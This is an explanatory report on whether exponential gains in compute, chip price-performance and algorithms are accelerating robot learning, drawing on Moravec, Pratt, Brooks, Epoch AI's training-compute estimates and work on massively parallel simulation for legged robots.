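# Whether exponential gains in compute and algorithms are speeding up robot learning, and how to test the claim

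## What the claim says and how robots learn

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which engineers train robots on data or practice instead of programming each motion by hand. A welding arm in a car factory usually follows a path that an engineer wrote in advance, which works as long as every car body arrives in the same place. A robot that empties a dishwasher cannot rely on a fixed path, because the cups are in slightly different places each time. It needs a policy, a trained program that turns what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, the pressure on its fingers) into its next action.

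Many people say that robots learn faster each year because computing gets cheaper and learning algorithms improve exponentially. Versions of this claim go back to the 1980s. Whether it holds depends a good deal on how the robot learns, because cheaper computing helps some methods far more than others.

### Learning to pick up a cup

In imitation learning, engineers train a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. An operator might use a hand controller to steer the robot's arm and pick up a cup two hundred times. Many times a second, a computer stores the camera images and the operator's command. A neural network then receives each stored image and produces its own command, and training adjusts the network to bring its commands closer to the operator's. The simplest version minimises the sum of (π(o) − a)² over all recorded moments, where π is the policy, o is what the robot sensed and a is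 the operator's command. Policies trained this way are prone to drift. If the gripper ends up two centimetres to the left of anywhere the operator took it, the network has no example to copy, and a small error leads to a larger one.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward. To teach a robot arm to pick up a cup, an engineer might award one point when the cup is ten centimetres above the table and nothing otherwise. At first the arm moves roughly at random and scores nothing. When an attempt succeeds, the algorithm makes the actions in that attempt slightly more probable, and over many rounds the average reward rises. A writer for UnHerd used the same task to explain that robotics had lagged behind other kinds of AI because nobody can make a real robot pick up a cup billions of times, which would take centuries. A billion attempts at ten seconds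 each would take about 317 years.

Engineers therefore often train the policy in a simulator, where thousands of virtual arms can work at once, and then run it on a physical robot. This is called sim-to-real transfer. A policy that depends on the exact weight and friction of the simulated cup will drop the real one. A common remedy is to vary those values at random during training, so that only a policy that works across the whole range scores well.

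A robot foundation model is a large model that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. This data may include recordings from many kinds of robot, along with images and text from the internet. To teach its own arm to pick up a cup from a table, a laboratory collects a modest number of demonstrations on that arm and trains the model further on them, so the adaptation is often imitation learning again. The laboratory hopes for transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were absent from training, such as a mug with an odd handle or a spoken request for the red cup.

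Imitation learning is limited by the time human operators spend demonstrating tasks, such as picking up a cup, and faster chips don't shorten that time. In a simulator, more compute gives the robot more practice almost directly. For a foundation model, more compute makes a larger network possible, but people still have to gather the robot recordings.

### Exponential growth and its look-alikes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is the time in which it doubles. If the quantity was x1 at one date and x2 after a further time t, the doubling time is

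T = t · ln 2 / ln(x2/x1)

For example, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the computing power available to individual AI and robotics programs at 30 MIPS (million instructions per second) in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998 (*When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, 1998). That is a 16.7-fold increase over four years, so the doubling time is T = 4 × 0.693 / 2.813, or 0.99 years. Any two increasing measurements yield a doubling time, whether or not the growth between them was exponential, so a serious fit needs many more than two.

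A power law looks like an exponential on a short stretch of data, but it has the form y = a·x^b, so every doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor. If a robot's error rate falls with the amount of training data to the power −0.3, each halving of the error takes about ten times as much data. An S-curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential, then bends and levels off under a ceiling. Success rates must eventually bend this way because they can't exceed 100%.

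These shapes matter most when one quantity drives another. If the data in the example double every two years, the error halves about every 6.7 years (2/0.3). The improvement is still exponential, but much slower than the growth in data. If skill rises by a fixed number of points each time the input doubles, exponential growth in the input produces linear growth in skill. Computer chess came close to this. By Moravec's account, chess programs climbed steadily from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. That is about 1,900 points over 23 doublings, or some 80 points per doubling. This figure attributes the whole gain to search, although Moravec also credited good ideas, stored openings and better scoring of positions.

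### Three claims in one, and the chain between them

The popular claim treats three separate statements as one. The first is that compute, data and simulated practice grow exponentially. The second is that learning a given skill takes exponentially less of these inputs over time. The third, drawn as a conclusion from the other two, is that robots get better at an increasing pace. Each statement can be true while the others are false. Compute can grow while algorithms don't improve. Sample efficiency, which is one divided by the number of interactions needed to reach a fixed level of skill, can double every year in simulated tests that have little to do with picking up real cups. Even when compute and sample efficiency both grow exponentially, robots in warehouses can keep improving at the same rate as before.

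Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note marked as rough, estimates that AI chips' computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. If algorithms double in efficiency once a year, the combined gain is a doubling every eight months, which helps explain why people expect robot learning to speed up too. The note expects an explosive expansion of robot factories, but it does not simply apply the pace of chips to robots. Its guess for robot technology is a doubling in efficiency "perhaps every 1-4 years", and it mentions that data on physical tasks is expensive to gather.

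Cheaper chips lead to better robots only through several steps. First, price-performance, the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, has to rise. Laboratories then have to spend the savings on more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The extra compute has to produce useful practice or a more capable model, and the resulting skill has to transfer from the simulator or the training data to a physical arm. Finally, the robot has to perform better in tests, and then in kitchens and warehouses, where the light changes, the gripper wears out and people get in the way.

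Growth can stop at any of these steps, and Moravec described a case in which it stopped at the first. From 1960 to 1990, general computer power grew a hundred-thousand-fold, but the power available to AI programs stayed at around 1 MIPS. The pioneers of the 1950s had used the largest computers of their day. When early programs disappointed and military support shrank after the Vietnam War, research groups made do with ageing machines. In the 1980s, a larger number of groups bought smaller machines, down to workstations at about $10,000 each. As computing got cheaper, laboratories spent less on each machine instead of giving their programs more compute.

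Later stages face different obstacles. A simulator can provide unlimited practice, but the simulated task may differ from the real one in ways that matter. Demonstrations accumulate only as fast as people record them. A test no longer measures progress once the best systems score near the maximum. A robot that succeeds nine times out of ten in the laboratory may be useless to a customer who needs it to succeed 999 times out of 1,000.

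### Moravec's comparison of computers with brains

Moravec made the classic version of the claim. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a personal computer to match the human brain's processing power in about forty years. His 1998 paper explained the reasoning in detail, starting from the premise that AI machines tend to improve as quickly as researchers get faster hardware.

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written robot vision programs that do similar work. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each of a million points. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes 100 million instructions per image, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its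 computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. He checked this figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so the check adds little support.

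Moravec based the date on how much computing $1,000 buys. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War and every 18 months in the 1980s, and he thought it was doubling about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. The result is sensitive to the doubling time. Reaching the target from the 500 MIPS of 1998 takes 17.6 doublings, which would end in about 2016 at 12 months per doubling, 2024 at 18 months and 2033 at two years.

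Moravec was roughly right about processing speed. Nvidia rates its GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, at around 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. This comparison makes the forecast look somewhat more accurate than it was, since the card reaches that speed only on calculations it can do in parallel, whereas MIPS count general instructions. Moravec also called for 100 million megabytes of memory, assuming one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The card has 24 gigabytes, about one four-thousandth of that.

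Robots with a person's general physical skill did not arrive along with the processing speed. Moravec had himself described why physical skills should come late. In 1988 he observed that it was fairly easy to get a computer to do well on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to get it to see and move about as well as a one-year-old child. The usual explanation for this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, is that natural selection had many millions of years to refine seeing and walking, and very little time to refine arithmetic. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that people take minutes and use hundreds of billions of neurons to do sums that a few hundred suitably wired neurons could do in milliseconds. Computers therefore beat people easily at arithmetic, but in perception they have to compete with abilities that evolution has refined.

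Moravec's 1998 paper presents the same idea as a landscape slowly covered by a flood. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Moravec expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048. His forecast for skilled robots was thus about two decades later than his forecast for hardware, and its date has not yet arrived.

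### Pratt's "Cambrian explosion"

Gill Pratt ran the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition held by the US Department of Defense's research agency in which robots had to drive a car, climb stairs and turn a valve. Only one of the top-scoring robots got through the 2015 finals without a fall or a restart, according to Ackerman and Guizzo's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*. That summer, in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, Pratt (2015) compared the state of the field with the period half a billion years ago when animal life diversified very quickly, possibly because animals had evolved vision.

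Pratt listed eight technical drivers: computing performance, design and manufacturing tools, energy storage, power efficiency of electronics, wireless communication, the scale of the internet, data storage, and the world's total computing power. Futurism presented all eight as exponential, but Pratt himself singled out computing, data storage and communications. All eight are inputs to robotics rather than measures of what a robot can do.

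The step from inputs to ability depended on two newer technologies, deep learning and cloud robotics. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on very large sets of examples. Cloud robotics lets every robot draw on the experience of all the others over a network. Pratt expected robots to look up stored experiences, share new ones quickly, practise in simulation and learn from people. Moravec had made the related point in 1998 that engineers can copy what one robot has learned into any number of others, whereas each animal has to learn for itself. If that works, robots become more competent as their numbers grow and sell in larger numbers as they improve, which is Pratt's "virtuous cycle".

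According to a summary on Afflictor, a blog that reprinted the article's opening, Pratt said the field would speed up once somebody solved the "generalizable knowledge representation problem", which means finding a way to store experience so that it applies to situations the robot has not met. He gave no date, writing "It is hard to tell". Hsu's *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means* quotes a further passage in which he called tipping points hard to predict.

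Pratt offers less support for exponentially improving algorithms than people who cite him tend to assume. He wrote that deep learning had surprised even experts with its speed, but he attributed this to large amounts of training data and computing power, and said the algorithms themselves "have existed for some time".

Pratt's forecast gave no date, so it cannot have missed one. He now thinks the time has come. *The architect of the DARPA Robotics Challenge On Humanoids* (2026) reproduces the start of an April 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article, under a headline in which Pratt declares that the moment of humanoid robots is "finally here" and a subheading that credits their improved "brains". This is an informed enthusiast's opinion, eleven years after the forecast, and it leaves open whether the exponential inputs were the cause.

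### Brooks on "exponentialism"

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company iRobot, has been the most persistent critic of this way of forecasting. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, counted "exponentialism" among seven common mistakes. People make this mistake when they see a quantity grow exponentially for a while and assume that it will keep doing so. For example, according to an Inverse article on the essay, the top model of Apple's iPod music player held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and 160 gigabytes in 2007. Storage therefore doubled every year, almost the same rate as for Moravec's computers between 1994 and 1998. Another ten years at that rate would have led to about 164,000 gigabytes in 2017, when the latest iPhone stored at most 256. Apple could have built larger players, but few people had more music to put on them. The iPod's growth was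 a burst, a rapid gain with a one-off cause, but no one could have told that from the storage figures up to 2007.

Brooks also denied that plentiful computing power brings capable software with it. Brooks's evidence was that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Programming is no longer a good example of what computers cannot do. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, states that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, though the figure is the company's own. Sceptics can also extrapolate wrongly, by assuming that a skill will stay out of reach because it has been so far.

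Brooks has not changed his position on physical skill. In the post *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that current humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well, despite the hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of dollars that investors are putting in. He also thinks that forecasters confuse the stages of a technology. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, and he gives deployment its own time scale.

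## The price of compute and how much of it robot learning uses

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew by about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, which is slightly faster than the two years in Forethought's note and much slower than the one year that Moravec saw in the late 1990s.

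### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch's figure is an average over actual purchases. For each quarter, Epoch divides the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

The sums cover 24 kinds of chip, so chips that sell in large numbers count for more than rare ones. Epoch fitted an exponential to the 12 quarterly values and got a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year. Price-performance rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters with one such jump are weak evidence for a steady rate, but a longer comparison gives the same figure. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys 37 times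 as much computing power. That is growth of 49% a year over nine years, though it compares two individual chips and not market averages.

Number precision complicates all such figures. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, and therefore less precise. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts plain operations per second, so a switch to shorter numbers can look like an improvement in the chips. Epoch largely removes this effect by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. But a laboratory that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training gets roughly twice as many operations for its money, and Epoch's measure leaves out that gain.

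Epoch calculates performance per dollar from a chip's peak speed on the specification sheet and its purchase price, excluding the server. For chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, but an outside buyer would probably have to pay more than Google does.

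For laboratories that rent their chips, including university groups, however, computing became more expensive in 2026, though the shortage behind the increase may pass. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing. It reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand from AI companies outran supply. A dollar of rent therefore bought about 28% fewer operations than five months earlier. Rents kept rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which put the rise since January at 35% for the H100 and 120% for the newer B200. Advertised prices are higher than those in actual transactions. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*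 (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October.

### Cheaper operations, larger budgets and larger training runs

The compute used in the largest training runs grows much faster than computing gets cheaper, though people often quote the first rate as if it were the second. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, the cost of training runs 3.5-fold, and the training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their time, 5-fold. These rates are consistent, since 3.5 times the money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys 5.2 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for about a quarter of that growth and bigger budgets for the rest.

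A company also spends much more on compute than its final training run costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At three AI companies that Epoch AI compared, final training runs used less than half of the compute for research and development. The same pattern appears in robotics on a smaller scale. *LAP* (2026) describes a robot model whose final version trained for about 50 hours on a block of 64 Google chips. The project's roughly 200 large runs, including rival models rebuilt for comparison, took over 4,000 hours on such blocks, about 80 times as long.

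### Epoch's count for robotic manipulation

Epoch AI has also estimated how much training compute goes into robotic manipulation, the handling of objects with an arm or a hand. It gathered candidate models from two public lists of robotics papers, suggestions by two robotics experts, its own database and a search for notable omissions. It kept the 26 models that their makers had tested on a physical robot and estimated the training compute of each.

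Epoch then picked out 14 "leading" models, defined as those whose training compute was among the five largest up to their release. The first five models in the dataset qualify automatically. CLIPort therefore counts as leading in 2021, although it used less compute than Google's QT-Opt had three years earlier. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time. It calculated 90% intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on many random resamples of the data and seeing how much the line moves.

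| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | Google, UC Berkeley | June 2018 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation | OpenAI | August 2018 | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| CLIPort | University of Washington, Nvidia | September 2021 | 2.9 × 10^18 |
| PaLM-SayCan | Google | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| RT-2 | Google DeepMind | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence | October 2024 | 6.1 × 10^22 |
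| GR00T-N1.5 | Nvidia | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Grok 4 (language model, for comparison) | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Epoch's fitted line for the training compute of robotic manipulation models rises from 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP in January 2018 to 2.3 × 10^24 in August 2025, a factor of about 85,000 in 7.6 years. Those endpoints imply that compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year, doubling every five and a half months. The same calculation gives a factor of 4.9 a year for frontier AI models. The frontier line was about 100 times higher in August 2025, which is the basis for Epoch's finding that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models.

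Both the level and the growth rate are rough estimates. At the end of the series, the 90% interval for robot models runs from 5.7 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a 21-fold range. The two largest entries, PaLM-SayCan and a related Google system called Inner Monologue, date from the summer of 2022. No later robot model in the dataset matches them, while the compute record for AI models in general rose almost 200-fold over the following three years. The largest robot model of 2025, a fine-tuned version of Nvidia's Cosmos at 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, used about 0.3% as much compute as Grok 4.

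Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the 85,000-fold rise. If compute per dollar grew 49% a year, a fixed budget would have bought about 21 times as much compute by the end of the period, or between 10 and 47 times over Epoch's interval. That rate was measured from 2023 onward, but the comparison between the P100 and the GB300 makes it reasonable to apply it to earlier years. Another factor of four for a move from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers still leaves a thousandfold increase. Some of that came from larger budgets, but much came from models that robotics laboratories adopted from other fields.

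### Borrowed models and uncounted simulation

Researchers usually estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a common rule for robot models. Passing T tokens (small pieces of text, image or movement) through N parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) takes about 2NT operations. Training part of the network takes three times as many, 6NT, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. Frozen parts, whose parameters stay fixed, take only 2NT.

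When a robot model is built on an existing network, its compute total depends on whether the earlier training counts. Epoch includes all the compute ever used to train any parameters that affect what the robot does. Its figure for RT-2 therefore covers PaLI-X, the vision-language model that Google DeepMind adapted to control a robot, and the two older models that went into PaLI-X. Epoch's reason is that this earlier training improves the robot's perception and planning.

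Including the base model's training compute makes robot training look much larger than it is. PaLM-SayCan used a frozen language model, PaLM, to choose among skills the robot already had, and its entry of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP equals Epoch's figure for PaLM. Epoch could separate out the robot-specific training for ten of the 26 models. Of these, GR00T-N1.5 used the most compute for robot-specific training, about 10^23 FLOP, or roughly a sixth of its total.

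Compute for robot-specific training has grown more slowly than Epoch's headline series. OpenAI's 2018 system, which turned objects in a robot hand, did not start from a pretrained model, so all of its 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP were robot-specific. GR00T-N1.5 used about 450 times as much robot-specific compute just under seven years later. That is growth of about 2.4 times a year, though an estimate from two points is crude. At that rate, chip price improvements of 49% a year could account for nearly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, compared with about a quarter in the series that includes compute from pretrained models.

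Epoch does not seem to have applied its rule to every entry. CLIPort uses the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained by going through 400 million captioned pictures 32 times. Epoch's figure for CLIPort, 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP, would allow only about 200 million operations per picture on each pass. CLIP's encoder needs far more than that, so the entry probably leaves out CLIP's training.

The rule also excludes compute used to run simulations or generate training data, which for robots can be most of the total. Nvidia used its Cosmos models, which generate video of physical scenes, to produce training data for GR00T-N1. The largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 20 times the total for GR00T-N1 and more than any entry in the dataset. Cosmos has other uses, so only a share of that compute should be attributed to GR00T-N1, but Epoch attributes none. *FineVLA* (2026) describes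 a similar case, a vision-language model with 397 billion parameters that writes detailed descriptions of robot actions. Fine-tuning it took about 40 hours on 256 Nvidia H200 chips. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip, the speed that Epoch's figures imply for the closely related H100, the run used at most 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The rule excludes all of this if the descriptions serve only as training data for other models.

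Connecting a robot to an outside AI model can multiply the robot's training compute total. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, mention that the robot maker Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help them work out what needs doing. Under Epoch's rule, such a robot's total includes the full training compute of the model it uses, which closes the gap to the frontier without any extra robot training.

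### The compute overhang

Epoch concludes that access to compute is not holding back robotic manipulation. Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also build much larger AI models, so they could train bigger robot models if they expected to gain from it. Epoch suggests that they don't because robot data is scarce and robot hardware is limited. If either constraint eases, robotics could draw on a large "compute overhang", meaning existing computing capacity that it cannot yet use well, and robots might then improve faster.

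The compute figures don't cover data. For that part of its argument, Epoch relies on private correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary, including a conference talk that compared the largest public robot datasets with the far larger text collection used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The 6NT rule shows how scarce data can limit the compute used in training. According to The Robot Report, Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of real-world recordings. If a model with three billion parameters processes 1,000 tokens for each second of recording, one pass through the collection takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Matching the compute of a 2025 frontier model would require thousands of passes, or a model thousands of times as large. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that its robots' success rates rose consistently as the training data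 grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, which also fits Epoch's view.

Even if Epoch is right, the overhang would allow only a temporary burst of growth in robotics' training compute. A hundredfold increase equals about three years of growth at 4.5 times a year. Once robotics had caught up with the frontier, its training runs could grow only as fast as frontier runs.

The most direct evidence against Epoch's inference would be an experiment in which a laboratory keeps its robot data fixed, uses ten times the compute and gets a clearly better robot. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claims that robot models improve predictably with more compute and data, but when both grow together it is hard to tell which one had been limiting the model. It would also count against the inference if small laboratories started much larger runs as soon as they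 had money. Epoch's argument is about companies such as Google and Nvidia, and a university group may well be short of chips. Generalist, which raised $400 million in 2026 according to Robotics 24/7's *Generalist raises $400M to scale physical AI*, could provide a test if it disclosed how its data and compute grew afterwards.

Simulation uses compute to produce training data. NVIDIA describes how the start-up Skild AI makes up for scarce data with simulated practice and internet video, and notes that a simulation can be copied across more chips. If simulated practice were as good as real recordings, a company short of data could buy more compute instead, and data scarcity would not explain the 1% figure. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument because it sells the chips. Large companies have not closed the gap this way, which suggests that simulated data is an imperfect substitute, or that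 they already spend heavily on simulation and Epoch's count leaves it out.

The overhang may also be of little use to robots. ameliakmichael, who writes about robotics on Substack, argues that robot models depend only weakly on progress in frontier models. Laboratories build on small vision-language models because these already understand commands well enough, and they mostly try to scale up their own models with their own data. If so, more robot data would lead to larger robot training runs, but most of the compute used to train frontier language models would remain irrelevant to tasks such as picking up a cup.

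Epoch's data end in July 2025, when a survey of papers and industry news found no convincing evidence of larger runs. Epoch left out Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, along with many other models, because it could not estimate their compute closely enough. Google built Gemini Robotics on Gemini 2.0, and Epoch estimates that two earlier Gemini models used 1.6 × 10^25 and 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Including Gemini Robotics would put the top robot model far above 1% of frontier training compute, unless it was built on a much smaller Gemini model.

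The robot-specific runs described in detail since then are small. In *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025), pretraining took two days on eight H100 chips, which is at most 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about one seventieth of the robot-specific figure for GR00T-N1.5. GEN-1, announced in April 2026, may well be larger. Generalist says it scaled up both data and compute, and The Robot Report describes the model as trained from scratch, so little of its total compute would come from previously trained networks. But hours of recordings aren't enough to calculate a FLOP count, and without one it is impossible to tell whether GEN-1 fits Epoch's trend.

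### Computing aboard the robot

A robot reaching for a cup has to correct its movements many times a second, while a language model can take several seconds to answer. The robot therefore needs either an onboard computer fast enough to run its policy or a quick and reliable connection to a data centre. This limits the size of the policy, however much compute was available to train it.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) estimates that MolmoBot, a current policy built on a vision-language model, uses 11.93 trillion operations to plan each short sequence of movements. Removing connections that the policy did not need cut this to 7.64 trillion.

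Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that Nvidia put on sale in August 2025, is rated at up to 2,070 trillion operations a second and draws at most 130 watts. The rating is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. It corresponds to about 520 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so at best the chip could process one of MolmoBot's original sequences in about a fortieth of a second. At that speed, a model with a trillion parameters, all of them in use, would need about four seconds to process 1,000 tokens. Such a model would not fit in Jetson Thor's 128 gigabytes of memory, because its parameters would take up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

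Smaller policies run on modest hardware. LAP's robots worked in real time with a single RTX 4090, the gaming card whose speed is close to Moravec's estimate for the brain. As long as policies have to stay this small, N in the 6NT rule can grow only slowly, so most additional training compute has to go into T, as more recordings or more simulated practice.

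## Faster simulation and shorter training times

Training a robot to walk in simulation took hours in 2019 and can now take minutes. Much of that saving came in one step around 2021, when researchers began running the simulation on the computer's graphics card instead of its main processor.

### Thousands of robots on one graphics card

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) used a personal computer to train policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a dog. Training the walking policy took four hours of computing and covered nine days of simulated time. Training a separate policy for getting up after a fall took eleven hours and covered 79 simulated days.

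Simulators of that period ran the physics on the main processor, which has few cores and so can simulate only a limited number of robots at once. Neural networks run faster on a graphics card, which does thousands of small calculations in parallel. If the physics runs on the main processor and the network on the graphics card, the computer has to copy data between them at every step, which can take up to 50 times as long as the graphics card's own work. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by running the simulation, the reward calculations and the policy on a single graphics card, using Nvidia's Isaac Gym simulator.

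The program trains 4,096 simulated copies of the ANYmal robot at once. At each step, it collects every robot's joint angles and speeds, along with the height of the ground at 108 points around it. The policy network processes all 4,096 sets of measurements in a single pass and returns a target angle for every joint. The simulator then calculates the forces and moves all the robots forward by a fiftieth of a second. Each robot earns a reward for following its commanded speed, minus penalties for collisions and jerky movement, and any robot that has fallen over starts again.

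After 24 steps, the learning algorithm updates the policy. Rudin and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard choice for this kind of training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a robot will collect from its current situation. It then makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less probable if they led to less. Each update uses 98,304 examples (4,096 robots × 24 steps).

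The full run of 1,500 updates uses about 147 million examples, or 34 days of simulated walking, and takes under 20 minutes. The robots gathered experience at about 2,500 times real time, compared with 54 times for the 2019 walking policy. The hours saved came from this faster practice, because the robots trained for nearly four times as much simulated time, on harder ground with stairs and obstacles.

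Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, then more slowly. If the number of examples per update stays fixed, adding robots also means fewer consecutive steps from each. PPO worked poorly with fewer than about 25 steps, or half a second of walking, because it needs data on what an action leads to.

The terrain gets more difficult as the robots improve. A robot that walks off the edge of its eight-metre square moves to a more difficult one, which may have higher steps, up to 20 centimetres. A robot that covers less than half its commanded distance goes back a level.

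### Randomised physics

To keep ANYmal's policy from relying on errors in the simulator, Hwangbo and colleagues measured what they could and randomised much of the rest.

ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, with delays that are hard to describe in equations. The team recorded more than a million measurements in less than four minutes of the real robot moving its legs, and used these to train a small network to predict the force each motor would produce. Without this network, a policy trained with idealised motors fell on its first step on the real robot, and so did one trained with a conventional motor model that the team had spent more than a week tuning. The team also varied the robot's body in training, using 30 versions of ANYmal with masses up to 15% too high or too low and centres of mass up to two centimetres off.

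Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a different coefficient of friction, between 0.5 and 1.25. They added noise to the sensor readings and shoved each robot every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to one metre per second in each horizontal direction.

Humanoids have more joints and fall over more easily, so researchers tend to randomise more. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, also varied the robots' mass, the stiffness of their joint control and the delay before a command takes effect. In their hardest setting, they shoved the robots every one to three seconds. This variation makes the policy more robust but the task harder to learn, and they note that it had raised humanoid training times back to several hours.

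### Algorithms that reuse old experience

PPO discards its examples after each update, because its calculations assume that the current policy chose the actions. Off-policy algorithms instead store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Their critic, Q, estimates the total future reward of taking action a in situation s, and training reduces the error

(Q(s, a) − [r + γQ(s′, a′)])²

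Here r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. The target in square brackets includes the critic's own estimate, so if that estimate is too high, the error can carry over into later targets and grow. This made off-policy training slow and unstable, and most laboratories that trained robots in simulation stayed with PPO.

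*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) showed that TD3, an existing off-policy algorithm, trains quickly with many parallel simulations and batches of 32,768 examples per update. This version solved a range of tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tests for a humanoid robot, in under three hours on one Nvidia A100. Earlier algorithms had failed many of the tests after 48 hours. Most of those earlier results came from runs published with the benchmark, so the comparison does not control for hardware. By December, the team had also stabilised FastSAC, a related algorithm that adjusts how much it explores at random, and had used both FastTD3 and FastSAC to train humanoids to walk in 15 minutes.

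*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took the approach further by making fewer but larger updates. It runs 1,024 simulated robots, so each step adds 1,024 transitions (records of a situation, an action, its reward and what came next) to a buffer that holds up to ten million. It then makes only two updates, each on 2,048 transitions drawn from the buffer, so each transition is used in about four updates on average. The paper's list of settings instead gives two updates per 2,048 new transitions, which would halve that figure. With a single simulated robot, FlashSAC makes one update for every new transition.

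To learn enough from so few updates, FlashSAC uses six-layer networks with about 2.5 million parameters, roughly five to twelve times the usual number for off-policy algorithms. Larger critics are more prone to runaway errors, so FlashSAC rescales the network's weights to a fixed length after every update and limits the size of the signals inside it. It also sometimes repeats the same random change to the robot's actions for several steps, so the robot tries a whole movement instead of trembling.

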